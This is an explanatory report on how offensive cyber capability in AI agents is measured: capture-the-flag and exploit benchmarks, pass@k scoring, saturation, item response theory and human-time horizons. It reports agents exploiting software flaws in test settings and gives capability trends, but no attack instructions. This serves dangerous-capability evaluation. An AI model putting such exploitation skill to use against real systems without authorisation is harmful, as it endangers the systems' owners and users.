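# Measuring the offensive cyber ability of AI agents with psychometric methods

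## Cyber tests for AI agents and the trouble with success rates

Offensive cyber ability is skill at finding weaknesses in software and using them to gain unauthorised access to computer systems. AI developers, government institutes and security companies measure this skill in AI agents, largely to judge how much harm a new model could do if misused. An agent is a language model plus its scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one).

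Evaluators usually publish a raw success rate, which is the share of tasks or attempts that succeed, with no adjustment for difficulty. This rate is easy to calculate but much harder to compare with a rate from another test, because evaluators build and score their tests in very different ways.

### The kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. An item might list four ways of storing passwords and ask for the safest. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) uses three sets of such questions, including SecEval, with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and CyberMetric, with about 10,000. Models of that time scored about 70% on the knowledge sets but only 20–40% in contests where an agent must attack its opponents' machines while defending its own, so a high knowledge score was a poor guide to what a model could do.

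In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, an agent must solve a self-contained security puzzle, such as a small website with a flaw in its login page, by finding a hidden string called the flag. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 professional-level tasks from competitions for humans. Without hints, the agents of 2024 solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken humans almost 25 hours. Less than two years later, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had solved nearly all the tasks, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

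In exploit-building benchmarks, the agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the code and an input that triggers the flaw, then has two hours to retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. A second AI agent then reads the record and rejects any success that relied on a different, easier flaw. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

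A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete a whole chain of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete one of them, The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, in April 2026, and AISI later saw a newer version of the model succeed in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the hardest has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

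Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, built *FrontierCyber* to test agents on real phones, databases and network services instead of simulated ones. The targets have no planted flaws. Irregular fixes the objective, starting position, tools and budget in advance so that runs can be compared.

### One attempt or many

The plainest success rate is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators who allow retries report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

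pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so its pass@8 on that task is about 83%. The success rate rises to 93% with twelve attempts and 97% with sixteen, although the agent's ability at the task has not changed.

The formula cannot be run backwards to turn a suite's published pass@8 into a pass@1, because the published score is an average over tasks with different values of p. Suppose agent A has a 20% chance on every task, while agent B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. B leads by 30% to 20% at pass@1, but A leads by 83% to 30% at pass@8. Both rankings are correct, because B is more useful to an intruder who gets one try before an alarm goes off, while A is more useful to one who can retry quietly.

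Real benchmarks differ in just this way. Epoch AI surveyed about fifteen cyber benchmarks, recorded how each one works, and combined them into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. The table shows eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Attempts behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 CTF tasks) | Finding the flag | pass@1 |
| CyberGym (1,507 known flaws) | A crash that the patched program does not share | pass@1 |
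| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | Finding the flag through the given flaw | pass@1 |
| ExploitBench (41 browser-engine flaws) | Share of 16 capabilities reached | pass@1 |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Share of attack steps completed | pass@1 |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench (405 smart contracts) | Exploiting the contract | pass@8 |
| OpenAI's CTF set | Finding the flag | pass@12, from 16 runs |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges (15 scenarios) | Reaching the final objective | pass@16 |

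Epoch AI reports a score of 100% for Claude Mythos Preview on SCONE-Bench, a set of programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain. Under a pass@8 rule, an agent that solved every task half the time would score 99.6%. OpenAI's CTF rule is less clear, because the company runs sixteen attempts and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best twelve of the sixteen, then a single success earns full credit and the rule is equivalent to pass@16. The usual estimate of pass@12 from one success in sixteen runs would be 75%.

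Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Epoch AI takes Cybench scores at pass@1 from a public leaderboard, whereas the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a pass@10 score of 25% for a model from Meta. Comparing that 25% with a leaderboard score would make the model look much stronger than it is. The task lists also vary. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues use 38 of Cybench's 40 tasks. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in another benchmark, CVE-Bench, and does not show the model the source code or a description of the flaw.

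Even a single evaluator may need more than one scoring rule. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on one suite of multi-step scenarios is 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different suite, it solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) "at least once". Comparing the 59% with the 91% shows little about which suite is harder. The same assessment gives GPT-6 Astra 63% on FrontierCyber's Easy challenges, 30% on the Medium ones and 39% on the Hard ones, so its overall rate would depend on how many challenges of each difficulty Irregular included. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%, rising slightly with the labelled difficulty, which is a reason to be careful with the labels as well.

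### Tasks nobody can solve, and tasks everybody can

On some benchmarks, no agent can score 100%. Epoch AI found that roughly 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. ExploitGym's maximum is far lower because its creators did not limit it to flaws that permit the required kind of attack. They told Epoch AI privately that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws do. If the maximum is 65%, Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

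Unsolvable tasks do little harm within one benchmark, because they shrink every agent's score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. But they make comparisons across benchmarks misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary on the model's release in September 2026. If OpenAI used the same tasks and the 65% ceiling is about right, the model had already solved around two thirds of the solvable tasks, though its score suggests that more than half the tasks were still within reach.

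A benchmark is saturated when the leading agents score close to the maximum. Epoch AI calls a benchmark functionally saturated when only faults in the test, such as wrong problem statements, keep scores below 100%, so any further gain is impossible or due to luck. It suspects that CyberGym is functionally saturated even after the correction to 95%.

Saturation had already confused one public debate. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This was partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, it was also because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so two agents would get similar scores even if their abilities differed widely. The gap between the models became visible on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, newer tests that were not yet saturated.

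By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which left no room to measure further improvement. On a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, noze reports 39.0% for the same model. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

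AISI spent five months creating Zero Energy, the range with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in each of its 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These success rates rank the older model below the other two but don't show how far below. They also rank the two newer models equally, although GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is also a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 about 7% of the time.

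A saturated suite can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or separate weaker models from one another, as Irregular points out. But evaluators can no longer use it to tell how strong the strongest agents are, which is usually what they want to know when judging danger.

### Failures that are not about skill

An attempt can also fail because the evaluator stopped it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a budget of 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Time limits have the same effect. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's winning runs on Zero Energy would have counted as failures.

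The scaffold also affects results. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the right pairing of model and scaffold could improve results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview scored 157 running in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 120 running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the scores compare combinations of model and scaffold rather than models alone.

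Some failures happen because the model holds back or the test is broken. Meta's testers noticed that on Cybench, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on solving a puzzle without taking any of the steps, a sort of half-refusal. AISI has found that bugs in the test environment can also stop an agent from solving a task. A raw success rate counts these failures as zeros, the same as when an agent tries hard and can't solve the task.

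### The examiners' version of the problem

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people's abilities and traits through tests. Much of it grew out of school and aptitude testing. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their graded tasks for French schoolchildren in 1905, and the College Board in the United States gave the first Scholastic Aptitude Test in 1926. Examining bodies have long had trouble comparing people who sat different exams, a problem AI evaluators will recognise. They cannot set the same questions every year, because questions leak. But when the questions change, 70% on this year's paper may be a better or worse performance than 70% on last year's.

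Psychometricians treat a test score as evidence about both the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the questions. A candidate who scores 55% on a hard test may be stronger than one who scores 70% on an easy test. If the tests share some questions or some candidates take both, a statistician can estimate how much of the gap comes from the tests and how much from the candidates. The main tool for this is item response theory. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes each response as depending on the respondent's ability and on the question's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger respondents from weaker ones. Psychometricians also calibrate the difficulty of questions before relying on them and check for questions that favour one group of test-takers over another of equal ability.

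Psychometric methods can treat agents as exam candidates and cyber tasks as questions. An ability estimate that accounts for task difficulty should change less than a success rate when an evaluator swaps the tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, shows a limit to this advantage. Every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and a simple item response model ranked the agents in the same order as their pass@1 scores. The model put tasks and agents on one scale, but there was no basis for a different ranking because every agent had attempted the same tasks equally often.

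These methods can improve the ranking only in the messier conditions that evaluators of cyber agents usually face, where agents attempt different tasks, some results are missing and the suites are too easy for the best agents. Do the methods make comparisons between agents more stable than raw success rates do under those conditions?

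## How item response theory puts ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory replaces the success rate with a formula for the chance that a given test-taker solves a given task. The theory grew out of a problem with exam scores. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, observed that the particular questions on a test can strongly affect how spread out the scores are, and worked out how scores relate to the trait the test measures. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, traces the theory's beginnings to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and credits Frederic Lord, who worked at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, with driving its development over the following decades.

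### The Rasch model

The simplest model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. According to *Georg Rasch*, an obituary in *Psychometrika*, he presented it in a 1960 book and in a paper he read at Berkeley that year, published as *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). The formula was older, and Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, credit Rasch mainly with adding the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered.

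An evaluator starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. If an agent of ability θ (the Greek letter theta) attempts a task of difficulty b, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(success) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Nobody observes θ or b directly, so software estimates them together by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

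The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |

A task's difficulty b is the ability θ at which an agent solves it half the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equals θ − b, so the scale is measured in log-odds units, or logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e.

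Suppose an agent of ability 1 attempts only tasks of difficulty 2, while an agent of ability 0 attempts only tasks of difficulty −1. The stronger agent's ability is one logit below the difficulty of its tasks, so it solves 27% of them. The weaker agent's ability is one logit above, so it solves 73%. Ranking the agents by raw success rate would put the weaker one first. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can correct this by converting each rate to logits and adding the difficulty of the tasks. A 27% rate is −1 logit, and adding 2 gives an ability of 1. A 73% rate is +1 logit, and adding −1 gives 0.

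If both agents attempt the same task, the stronger one's chance of success is 73% against the weaker one's 50% at difficulty 0, 27% against 12% at difficulty 2, and 1.8% against 0.7% at difficulty 5. The gap in percentage points changes with the task, but the stronger agent's odds of success are always 2.7 times the weaker agent's, because the difficulty b cancels out of the ratio. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It is the main mathematical reason to hope that ability estimates could be more stable than success rates.

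Only differences on the scale have meaning. If an evaluator adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, each θ − b and each predicted chance of success stay the same. The zero point is therefore a convention. Truong and Koyejo usually set it at the average ability of the models in the data, so adding a batch of weak models would raise the other models' scores even though none of them had improved. An ability of 1.3 in one analysis may mean something quite different from 1.3 in another, and it makes no sense to call an agent of ability 2 twice as able as an agent of ability 1.

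### The two-parameter model

Under the Rasch model, every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. Real tasks vary in this respect. A puzzle whose description is vague, or whose simulated server sometimes crashes, may defeat a strong agent almost as often as a weak one. The statistician Allan Birnbaum allowed for such differences in his contribution to a 1968 book by Lord and Melvin Novick, as the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) recounts. His two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a further number, a:

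P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new number, a, is the task's discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises near the task's difficulty. If a is 2, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and an agent one unit below it 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so a single result does little to distinguish them. Setting a to 1 for every task gives the Rasch model again. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every a changes no prediction, so an evaluator who lets a vary must fix the scale's unit as well as its zero, for instance by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

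A high discrimination shows only that a task separates agents sharply along whatever the suite measures. Baker points out that a question's difficulty and discrimination don't show whether it measures the intended ability, which is a matter of validity.

Varying discrimination also weakens specific objectivity, because the ratio of two agents' odds now depends on a. It can also make the order of difficulty depend on the agent. For example, one task might have b = 0 and a = 0.5, and another b = 0.5 and a = 2. The second task is harder for an agent of ability −1, which solves the first 38% of the time and the second 5% of the time. It is easier for an agent of ability 2, which solves the first 73% of the time and the second 95%.

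Psychometricians have argued for decades about how to handle tasks that differ in discrimination. Rasch's followers hold that such tasks do not measure the same thing and that test-makers should discard those that do not fit the model. Their opponents prefer to keep the tasks and model the differences. Truong and Koyejo recommend the Rasch model where it fits well enough and a more complex one where it does not. Discarding a cyber task can waste months of work, since a single range can take that long to build.

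Further parameters deal with particular kinds of test. A candidate who doesn't know the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question can still guess it about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter model adds a floor to the probability of a correct answer. Cyber knowledge questions need this floor, but capture-the-flag tasks hardly do, because no agent will guess a long hidden string. Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) also describe a model with a ceiling below 100%, for questions that may have no valid answer. This ceiling would suit benchmarks such as ExploitGym, where many of the flaws probably do not permit the required attack.

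Machine-learning researchers began applying these models to their own systems around 2016, judging by the earliest such studies that Lalor and Rodriguez cite. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) fitted one item response model to the results of 18 language models on 29 datasets, and found that several popular datasets could no longer separate the strongest systems. Later studies apply the method to agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses ability and difficulty to predict which programming tasks a coding agent will solve. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to agents that find and repair security flaws.

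### Information and standard error

An ability estimate is only as good as the tasks behind it. A task that an agent is almost certain to solve, or almost certain to fail, reveals little about the agent's ability. Statisticians measure how much a result reveals by its information, which for the two-parameter model is

information = a²P(1 − P)

P is the agent's chance of solving the task. The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes predictable. Discrimination, a, is squared, so one task with a = 2 that an agent solves half the time gives as much information about its ability as four tasks with a = 1 that it also solves half the time.

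Information adds up across tasks, and the total determines the standard error of the ability estimate, which is the typical size of its random error:

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

The table applies the formula to three suites in which every a is 1. For comparison, the last column gives the standard error of the raw success rate.

| Suite | Total information | Error of the ability estimate | Error of the success rate |
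|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, each solved 50% of the time | 10 | 0.32 logits | 7.9 points |
| 40 tasks, each solved 95% of the time | 1.9 | 0.73 logits | 3.4 points |
| 6 tasks, each solved 95% of the time | 0.285 | 1.87 logits | 8.9 points |

When the forty tasks are easy for the agent, the standard error of its success rate falls by more than half, while the standard error of its estimated ability more than doubles. Both standard errors are correct, because near the top of the range a large change in ability changes the success rate only slightly. An agent needs about 0.12 logits more ability to go from 50% to 53%, but almost a whole logit more to go from 95% to 98%. On a saturated benchmark, the success rate can therefore have a narrow error bar even when ability is very uncertain. It would take about 210 of the easy tasks to estimate ability as precisely as forty well-matched ones.

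Six easy tasks are close to useless for this purpose. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which makes it more than seven logits wide here. That is wider than the range from −3 to 3 in which, Baker notes, abilities usually fall. The formula is also only a rough approximation with so few tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. A higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable, so the best-fitting ability from those runs alone is infinite. Evaluators can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the results, about which abilities are plausible. But how far the agent's estimated ability exceeds the range's difficulty then depends largely on the prior.

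Older test theory gives one standard error for all the scores in a population. In item response theory, the error varies with ability, so a suite of tasks can measure mid-range agents well and the best ones badly. *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018), a guide to testing software, cites a 1996 paper by the psychologist Susan Embretson that put this difference first among those between the two approaches.

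Evaluators can also use information to choose tasks. Luo and colleagues calibrated 353 repair tasks on six language models, each running in two scaffolds, and then tested three models not used in the calibration. After each result, their program picked the task expected to provide the most information about that agent. Its ability estimate came within their error target of the full-pool estimate after 140 tasks, compared with 181 when it picked tasks at random. This saving is useful but modest, and it depends on having tasks near the agent's level, which a saturated suite lacks.

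### When the ranking cannot change

One might expect the Rasch model to give an agent more credit for solving hard tasks. It does not, if all the agents attempted the same tasks equally often. The reason is visible in the probability of an agent's whole record. If S is the number of successes and B is the sum of the difficulties of the solved tasks, the probability is

exp(θS − B) / [the product of (1 + exp(θ − b)) over all attempted tasks]

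The agent's ability θ and its results appear together only in the term θS. Swapping one solved task for another changes B, but this multiplies the probability by the same factor for every θ, so the best-fitting θ does not change. Statisticians call S a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information about ability in the results. The best-fitting θ is the value at which the expected number of successes equals S, and it rises with S. Ranking agents by ability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by raw score, as it did when the model was fitted to the complete results of *CWE-bench*.

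If one agent solves the twenty easiest of forty tasks and another solves the twenty hardest, both get the same ability estimate. But the second result is so improbable under the model that the evaluator should look for another explanation, such as that solutions to the hard tasks leaked into the agent's training data.

The two-parameter model can rank agents differently from their raw scores, because it weights each success by the task's discrimination (a). Suppose three tasks have a = 0.5 and two have a = 2. An agent that solves only the first three scores 60%, with a weighted total of 1.5. An agent that solves only the other two scores 40%, but the model ranks it higher because its weighted total is 4. A task's difficulty still doesn't affect its weight. In practice the change in ranking may be small. When Luo and colleagues fitted both models to the same results, the two ability rankings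 had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Even when every agent attempts the same tasks, one benefit of the Rasch model is that it puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. An agent's ability and a task's difficulty together predict its chance of success on that task, whereas a success rate describes performance on a whole suite. An evaluator can then say that an agent has an even chance at tasks of a certain kind, which is closer to what a judgement about danger requires. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a Rasch model fitted to agents' results gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. The model had already been fitted to those results, so the figure shows that abilities and difficulties can summarise them well, but not how well they would predict new results.

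The model also yields the standard errors described above and helps find faulty tasks. If strong agents keep failing a task that weak agents solve, the grader may be wrong. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose grader in one case accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". After psychometric checks led researchers to remove about 8.8% of the questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models, and its score went from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removing those questions cannot explain the whole increase, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed all of them, its score could have risen only to 88.7%. The example still shows how much faulty questions can affect a ranking.

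Item response theory helps most when the data are incomplete. The calculation uses only actual attempts, so a task that an agent never attempted does not count as a failure. Two agents can face different tasks, as in the reversal above, and still receive abilities that can be compared, provided the difficulties are on one scale. The agents' order by ability can differ from their order by raw score.

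### The stability argument

The case for using these methods on cyber agents can be set out as an argument with six premises.

1. Evaluators can calibrate difficulty, which means putting a trustworthy number on each task. In the reversal, the stronger agent's 27% only became an ability of 1 because the difficulty of its tasks was known.

2. The test-taker is well defined. The number θ describes whatever produced the results, including the scaffold and the budget. *Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model across several agent benchmarks and keeps, for each model on each benchmark, the scaffold with the most successes. One model's ability may therefore rest on several different agents. The scoring rule matters too. On the logit scale, the rise from 20% at pass@1 to 83% at pass@8 looks like a gain of three units.

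3. The test suites share tasks or agents. Suppose one group of agents attempts only one suite, and a second group attempts only another. An evaluator could add any constant to the first group's abilities and to the difficulties of the first suite without changing a single prediction. The results could not show whether the first group is stronger or its suite is easier.

4. One ability accounts for the results, and the tasks are locally independent. Local independence means that, once an agent's ability is known, its success on one task says nothing about its success on another. Sijtsma and Junker, in a historical review, name this as one of the theory's two general assumptions, alongside the assumption that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The steps of a cyber range are an obvious worry, since an agent that cannot get past one step may never reach the next.

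5. Tasks work alike for all agents, so that two agents of equal ability have the same chance on any given task, whoever built them. Truong and colleagues think this is a particular risk with AI, because models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these could make a task easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability.

6. There are enough data to estimate the abilities and difficulties with useful precision.

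If all six premises hold, comparisons between agents do not depend on which tasks the evaluators used, apart from random error. If one agent were tested on one suite in spring and another on a different suite in autumn, their abilities would be on the same scale, and the difference between them would be about the same if the suites were swapped.

The algebra behind this conclusion is correct, but the conclusion applies to real agents only if their results follow the formula, and they may not. Truong and colleagues therefore call the independence of ability estimates from the choice of tasks "an aspiration" that depends on using the right model.

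Some failures would be easier to notice than others. If there are too few data, the standard errors are large. If two suites have no tasks or agents in common, an evaluator can see that in the response matrix. But if agents have several distinct cyber skills, or some tasks favour one developer's models, the software will still return an ability for every agent, often with a small standard error. The ranking would again depend on the choice of tasks, and an evaluator couldn't tell this from the error bars.

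## Task difficulty measured by human working time

The stability argument depends on a reliable measure of each task's difficulty, such as how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this idea to measure AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR wanted a general and intuitive way to compare benchmarks, which were saturating increasingly quickly. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, but other evaluators have used the method to track how fast AI agents are improving at offensive cyber tasks.

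### From working time to a horizon

METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours.) METR then runs each agent about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve to that agent's results:

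P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s is the slope of the agent's curve. The logarithm of t replaces the difficulty b, and the logarithm of h replaces the ability θ. The logarithms are to base 2, so one unit on this scale is a doubling of working time.

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h and 80% when t equals h / 2^(1.39/s). The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve widens the gap. In METR's original results, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

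According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR reported a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A curve with a slope of 0.95 fits both figures, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 60%. The curve predicts success on 96% of five-minute tasks, 26% of two-hour tasks and 5% of eight-hour tasks.

The 55 minutes refer to human working time, not to how long the agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. An agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a human an hour. The curve also does not show when agents go wrong during a task, although some researchers have read it as if an agent ran a certain risk of a fatal mistake with each minute's worth of human work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why results from tasks of different lengths cannot establish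 how this risk changes as a task goes on.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without failing on one kind of task, and a 10% chance on another. On an equal mixture of the two, it completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. The risk of failure per hour is constant within each task, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because most of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

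### Fixing difficulty from outside

The curve resembles the two-parameter model from item response theory, in which evaluators estimate abilities and difficulties together from the response matrix. In the time-horizon method, they instead set the difficulties in advance from human working time, so they estimate only a horizon and a slope for each agent.

Each agent's curve therefore depends only on its own results, so adding weak models to the data doesn't change the other agents' horizons. Two test suites can be compared even if they share no tasks or agents, because human time puts both on one scale, provided that an hour of human time represents the same difficulty in each.

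When difficulty is set by human working time, agents' results cannot correct a wrong value. If people need six hours for a tedious search that a short program completes in seconds, the method still treats it as a six-hour task. Random errors in the times also flatten the fitted curve, because agents solve some tasks that are really shorter than their recorded times and fail some that are longer. The flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon.

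In the two-parameter model, each task has its own slope, called the discrimination. Here each agent has its own slope instead, so the order of two agents can depend on the threshold. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, while an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. The first agent is ahead at 50% but behind at 80%, so neither horizon alone is enough to determine which agent is better.

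The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for the models, and replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with log time. Their version also better predicted results held back from the fitting.

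An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Over a range of task lengths where difficulty rises little, a model's horizon can double several times with little gain in ability. Cyber tasks may have such ranges too, perhaps at different lengths, and the published doubling times for cyber ability don't account for them.

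### Three studies of cyber horizons

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded hobby project, Sean Peters applied the method to five datasets. Peters is a software engineer, not a security professional, and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks would take an expert.

| Dataset | Tasks | Human time | Where the times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Estimates, anchored by tasks completed by hand |
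| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' puzzles) | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| NYU CTF (university contests) | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | AI-assisted estimates |
| Cybench (professional contests) | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | First-solve times |

About two thirds of the 552 tasks were terminal commands, and all the long tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles. Each model had one attempt per task and, on the puzzles, could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019.

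The smaller model o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two larger flagship models. Peters checked the records, found no obvious grading errors, and concluded that chance was the most likely explanation. Each model had only one attempt per task, and few tasks were longer than ten minutes, so a handful of lucky successes could change the order. Such a study is therefore a poor basis for ranking models with similar results.

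A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, covered 15 models, compared with Peters's nine. It used the same five datasets and added two benchmarks of real software flaws, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, as Peters had proposed in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). According to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026), the study had 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024.

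These horizons are far longer than Peters's trend would suggest. The two best models in the Lyptus study came eight to ten months after his best models. At one doubling every five months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to between 18 and 24 minutes in that time, not three hours. Models may have improved faster than the trend, but the Lyptus study also used different tasks, human times and limits on the agents. The gap between the two studies' horizons is therefore poor evidence of thirtyfold progress.

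The long-run trends also differ. Both start with GPT-2, a model from 2019, but Peters found that the horizon doubled about every five months, and Lyptus found that it doubled every 9.8 months. The treatment of the oldest models could explain much of this gap. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes in mid-2025 to late 2019 gives a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any task he tested.

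The third study, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), uses AISI's own suite of "narrow" tasks. Each tests a specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does, in a self-contained setup. The study reports 80% horizons, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

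In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the revised one. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then had horizons well above both trends.

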